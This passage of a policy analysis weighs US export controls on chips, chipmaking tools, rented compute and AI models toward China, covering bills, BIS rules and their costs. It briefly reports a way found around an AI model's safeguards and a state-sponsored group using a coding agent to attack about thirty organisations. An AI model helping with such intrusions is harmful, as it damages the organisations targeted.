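In January 2024 Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) asked GAO to assess how effective the chip controls were, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published that December, instead reviewed how BIS had written the rules and what companies found difficult about them. It states, "We did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives."

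GAO's evidence came from 145 public comments and from interviews with four chip companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations. It is therefore useful for understanding the costs to American business but includes almost nothing about China. GAO reviewed BIS again in June 2025, but that study covered staffing and information sharing.

Neither BIS nor GAO appears to have published an estimate of what the controls changed in China. BIS does have figures on its own work. For example, it told GAO that it had received 66 applications under one of the exceptions to the rules. Its 2024 survey of mature-node chips measured how much American industry relies on Chinese factories.

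The *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to review every chip control on China. For each control, the bureau would have to report the original purpose and the effect on China's military, chipmaking and AI. It would also have to report how much revenue American companies lost, whether Chinese or allied companies gained it, and which controls, if any, had failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April 2026, according to the committee record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

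This is the best official plan for an evaluation so far, but the bill states at the outset that the controls "have impacted" China's military modernisation, which is one of the things the study is supposed to find out. It gives no method for estimating what would have happened without the controls. It also calls for a separate assessment of each control, though several affect the same companies at the same time. And a study due in 2027 or 2028 would come too early to detect much effect on China's weapons.

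The controls make such a study harder. American and allied chip firms have lost much of their presence in China and reportedly can no longer follow its industry as closely, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

### Deny China all advanced chips and tools

The strictest policy would keep all advanced accelerators, and the machines used to make them, from everyone in China. It is meant to address the small-buyer problem, and would affect the PLA mainly through the civilian companies whose AI models it uses. The policy is based on the assumption that older accelerators are dangerous in large numbers, so A100s would stay banned along with the newest chips.

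A bipartisan group introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. The bill would ban sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own jurisdiction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, supports it.

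The main difficulty is that two US allies, the Netherlands and Japan, make many of the machines, and their export control laws are narrower. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which compared the controls after the October 2023 rules, found that Japan required licences for 23 types of technology without naming China as a concern, and that the Dutch controls covered only a few products. Giving the European Commission its own powers would require the approval of all 27 member states. A deadline might get allies to act sooner, but it could also backfire. Companies told GAO that foreign manufacturers were already replacing American parts, which can reduce US jurisdiction.

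If Washington is going to pressure its allies over anything, lithography machines are a good choice. Even CSIS's sceptics concede that controls on equipment can work, because the machines are hard to smuggle.

Chips are much harder to contain. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million dies for its Ascend processors. At two dies per 910C, that is enough for a million accelerators, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the Nvidia chips smuggled by the end of 2025. BIS's November 2026 rule responds to this kind of fraud. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted accelerators unless BIS had approved the designer, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise.

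### Sell China older accelerators

A second policy would let American companies sell accelerators that are a fixed distance behind the best. It revives the old two-generations rule for a different product. This policy makes sense only if older accelerators are militarily harmless, or if China could make equally good ones anyway.

The January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 is the closest to this of any policy in force. It followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Its supporters hope sales will keep China dependent on American technology.

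Limiting each chip's speed does little if a buyer can make up for it by ordering more chips. Three A100s can replace one H100 in training, and the PLA's translation and image-recognition work runs well on either. The H200 policy does cap quantity, but at half the number of the same product sold in the United States, so a company that sold a million there could sell 500,000 to China.

Moolenaar's answer is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, which would limit both speed and quantity. No chip for China could perform more than 10 percent better than the best AI chip that China designs and mass-produces itself. Huawei's 950DT has a TPP of about 8,750 on 16-bit numbers, so the limit would be

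8,750 × 1.1 ≈ 9,600

An A100, at 4,992, would be within the speed limit, while an H200, at about 15,800, would exceed it. But a Chinese chip can be used to set the limit only if its maker can supply a quarter of the demand from China and the other countries the bill covers. If no Chinese chip qualifies, the government would have to refuse every application.

The second limit is much stricter. Licences would face a presumption of refusal once those countries' total compute, including what they rent abroad, exceeded 5 percent of US compute. China alone had already passed that limit at the end of 2025. Even if all of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents had been in the United States, the limit would have been 1.1 million, and Chinese companies owned 1.9 million.

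The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the bill as a clear standard for sales. At first it would work more like a ban, because the American total would have to reach 38 million before China's 2025 stock fit under the cap, and by then China's stock would have grown too. A better Huawei chip would loosen the bill's speed limit by letting Nvidia sell faster chips, but a larger number of Huawei chips would tighten the cap by using up the room for imports.

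The United States can also use any lag as leverage in negotiations. Former officials worry that Washington is trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The government's plan to take a share of the proceeds from licensed sales also raises a legal question because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

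### Extend the controls to mature-node chips

The logical way to target weapons is to restrict the chips they contain, which are mostly mature-node chips. This works only if China still needs foreign suppliers, and for ordinary processors and power chips it largely does not. China has more than a quarter of the world's capacity at many mature nodes and sells chips worldwide, including to Pentagon suppliers. Banning sales of such chips to China would mostly move orders from American companies to Chinese ones.

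Restricting the equipment is more plausible. Factories use deep-ultraviolet machines for 28 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones, so the MATCH Act's ban would slow both. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* predicted that Japan's limits on tools would hold back Chinese expansion at 14 and 28 nm. But the PLA doesn't need that expansion, because its missiles use so few chips that China's existing factories can easily supply them.

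Supporters can reply that the aim is to stop China from dominating a market that Western carmakers and arms makers depend on. That aim is reasonable, but it concerns economic security, so the control shouldn't be judged by its effect on Chinese missiles. Restrictions on buying Chinese chips suit that aim better than restrictions on selling to China. From December 2027, for example, American law will largely bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from SMIC and two Chinese memory makers.

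The best remaining targets for controls aimed at weapons may be special materials, such as the crystals in infrared sensors and the gallium nitride in radar amplifiers. But even these controls would come late. In September 2023, the Chinese state conglomerate CETC announced a gallium nitride radar chip with record power output, according to CSIS.

### Ban only military buyers

End-user bans forbid sales to the PLA and its suppliers but allow sales to most buyers in China. The chip's age hardly matters under this approach, which assumes that even a new accelerator is harmless in civilian hands and will stay there. Companies tend to prefer it because they lose the fewest sales, and some that commented on the 2022 and 2023 rules asked BIS to be more "surgical".

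The PLA's purchase records are the main evidence against relying on such bans. Ansari (2026) describes an engineering problem with them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it goes to a third country and stop forbidden customers from renting it, but they don't provide the means to do any of this.

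The H200 policy leaves much of this work to the Chinese importer, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to refuse to serve its own country's military. It has no obvious reason to do so, and American officials would have no obvious way to find out if it didn't.

Engineers have proposed adding circuits to chips that would count each chip's calculations and stop it when a licence runs out. Ansari cites an estimate that these circuits would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began in early 2027, they would become common between mid-2032 and 2035, but the chips already in China would still lack them.

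End-user bans are still worth having, though they work best as an addition to a broader control. They cost little, let prosecutors charge violators, and probably explain part of the delay and high prices that PLA units face.

### Control rented compute

The November 2026 rule on remote access assumes that the amount of compute matters and that its location and age don't.

Before the rule, Chinese companies had owned chips abroad as well as rented them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and some exporters apparently took this to mean that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies no longer needed licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated on 31 May that the subsidiaries still needed them, because the licence requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. By then Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips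 through foreign subsidiaries, "very likely at scale", former State Department official Chris McGuire said in a post that Reuters quoted. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off the chips already bought.

A customer can get round the remote-access rule by renting from several companies, because the threshold of about 760 H100s applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that works as a unit. Six unconnected data centres just below the threshold could supply about 4,500 H100s, enough to run the AI assistants for 100,000 officers described earlier. Splitting a large training run this way is far less practical because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The rule should therefore hinder a company training a frontier model much more than one that only runs finished models.

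Cloud companies can monitor how customers use their chips. They already record chip-hours and power use for billing, and software can recognise AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs can be false alarms if training runs are rare. If 100 jobs in 10,000 are training runs and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. But a provider can investigate the 590 flagged jobs and end a rental at any time, whereas nobody can cut off access to a chip that has been sold.

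### Control the AI models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

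The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and withdrew the requirement four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the withdrawal followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable was back online worldwide on 1 July, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

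The reason for the order is disputed. Officials acted after another company reported a way around Mythos's safeguards, which Anthropic called a misunderstanding. According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, a report based on a single source suggested that the government also feared a China-linked group had gained access to the model and might copy it.

The case for controlling models gets stronger if older accelerators are good enough to run them. A PLA unit with forty A100s has enough hardware for a large translation office but may lack the best model. It might not need the A100s if it can use a model hosted by a US company. In 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few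 of the break-ins succeeded, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered models, by requiring licences to export the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The June order went further by restricting the use of a model that never left Anthropic's computers.

Software is very hard to contain. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as a munition, but it largely gave up those controls by 2000 because the methods had spread through published research and free software. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI either.

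Allies also react badly when they could lose access overnight. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open models were an obvious choice. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because Washington could deny it GPS.

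The encryption example is less convincing for the very best models, because few people can train one and Kimi K3's results suggest that a lead of even a few months can matter in hacking. A company could protect that lead without cutting off a whole continent by giving its most dangerous model only to customers it has checked. The June order lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to show any effect on China.

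Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on training compute with controls on access to finished models, because people will eventually get around any single control. That seems sensible, although each added control gives allies and American companies something new to object to.

### What the controls cost the United States

Companies told GAO that they had lost business because of the rules, and therefore money for research. The loss matters less to companies like Nvidia, which has had trouble making enough chips for its other customers and can usually sell them the accelerators it can't sell in China. The H200 policy reflects this shortage by requiring exporters to certify that American customers have enough supply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

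Makers of chipmaking tools are in a worse position, because a foreign rival may be free to take the sale. If a Japanese competitor wins the order, China still gets the machine. Two companies told GAO that poor coordination with allies hurt toolmakers more than chip designers. If a toolmaker always spends 12 percent of its revenue on research and development, every $1 billion of lost sales cuts that spending by $120 million.

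China has also retaliated. In May 2023 it barred critical infrastructure operators from buying chips from the American company Micron. In July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. In August Intel abandoned a $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower after Chinese regulators failed to approve it, according to CSIS. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States.

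Weapons use gallium in radar amplifiers and often use germanium in infrared lenses. China refines nearly all the world's new gallium. A chip control could therefore make American radars more expensive while doing little to Chinese ones.

Rare earths, which go into the strong magnets in missile fins and aircraft motors, have given Beijing even more leverage. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which would have closed one of the list's biggest gaps. Ten days later China announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, and in November each government suspended its measure for a year. China also restricts exports for reasons other than chip controls, and its April 2025 rare-earth licences followed American tariffs. But in this case retaliation led Washington to suspend a control meant to keep chips from the buyers it worries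 about most.

### Relax the controls and compete by other means

Some critics would rather put the effort into staying ahead of China. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative" in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*. They want far more public money for chip research, a steady supply of engineers and support for Western manufacturers, though they accept that keeping the most advanced technology from China makes sense. Nvidia goes further and wants to sell to China.

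They also reject the comparison with CoCom. The Cold War controls covered large, slow-changing goods such as aircraft engines, and the United States sold the Soviet Union little except grain. Chips are small, they change every year or two, and the Chinese and American industries have become intertwined since the 1990s.

Relaxing the controls makes sense only if better accelerators would make little difference to the PLA, or if China will soon make its own. The first is plausible for most of what the PLA does today, but less so for hacking. The second looks wrong for this decade if Huawei's share of world output shrinks as Epoch AI expects.

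A government can fund research at home without allowing accelerator sales to China. Advocates of looser controls answer that the sales would help pay for the research. That is a fair point for toolmakers but a weaker one for Nvidia, which may not regain the Chinese market. *Balancing the Ledger* concluded that there was "no way back" to the pre-pandemic chip trade, and Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s that Washington had approved suggests that this was right.

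Relaxing the controls by mistake would be hard to undo, and so would keeping them too long. China could keep using the accelerators it had bought for years after a government reimposed the controls. A government can lift controls in a day, but if it waits too long, its companies may already have lost their Chinese customers for good.
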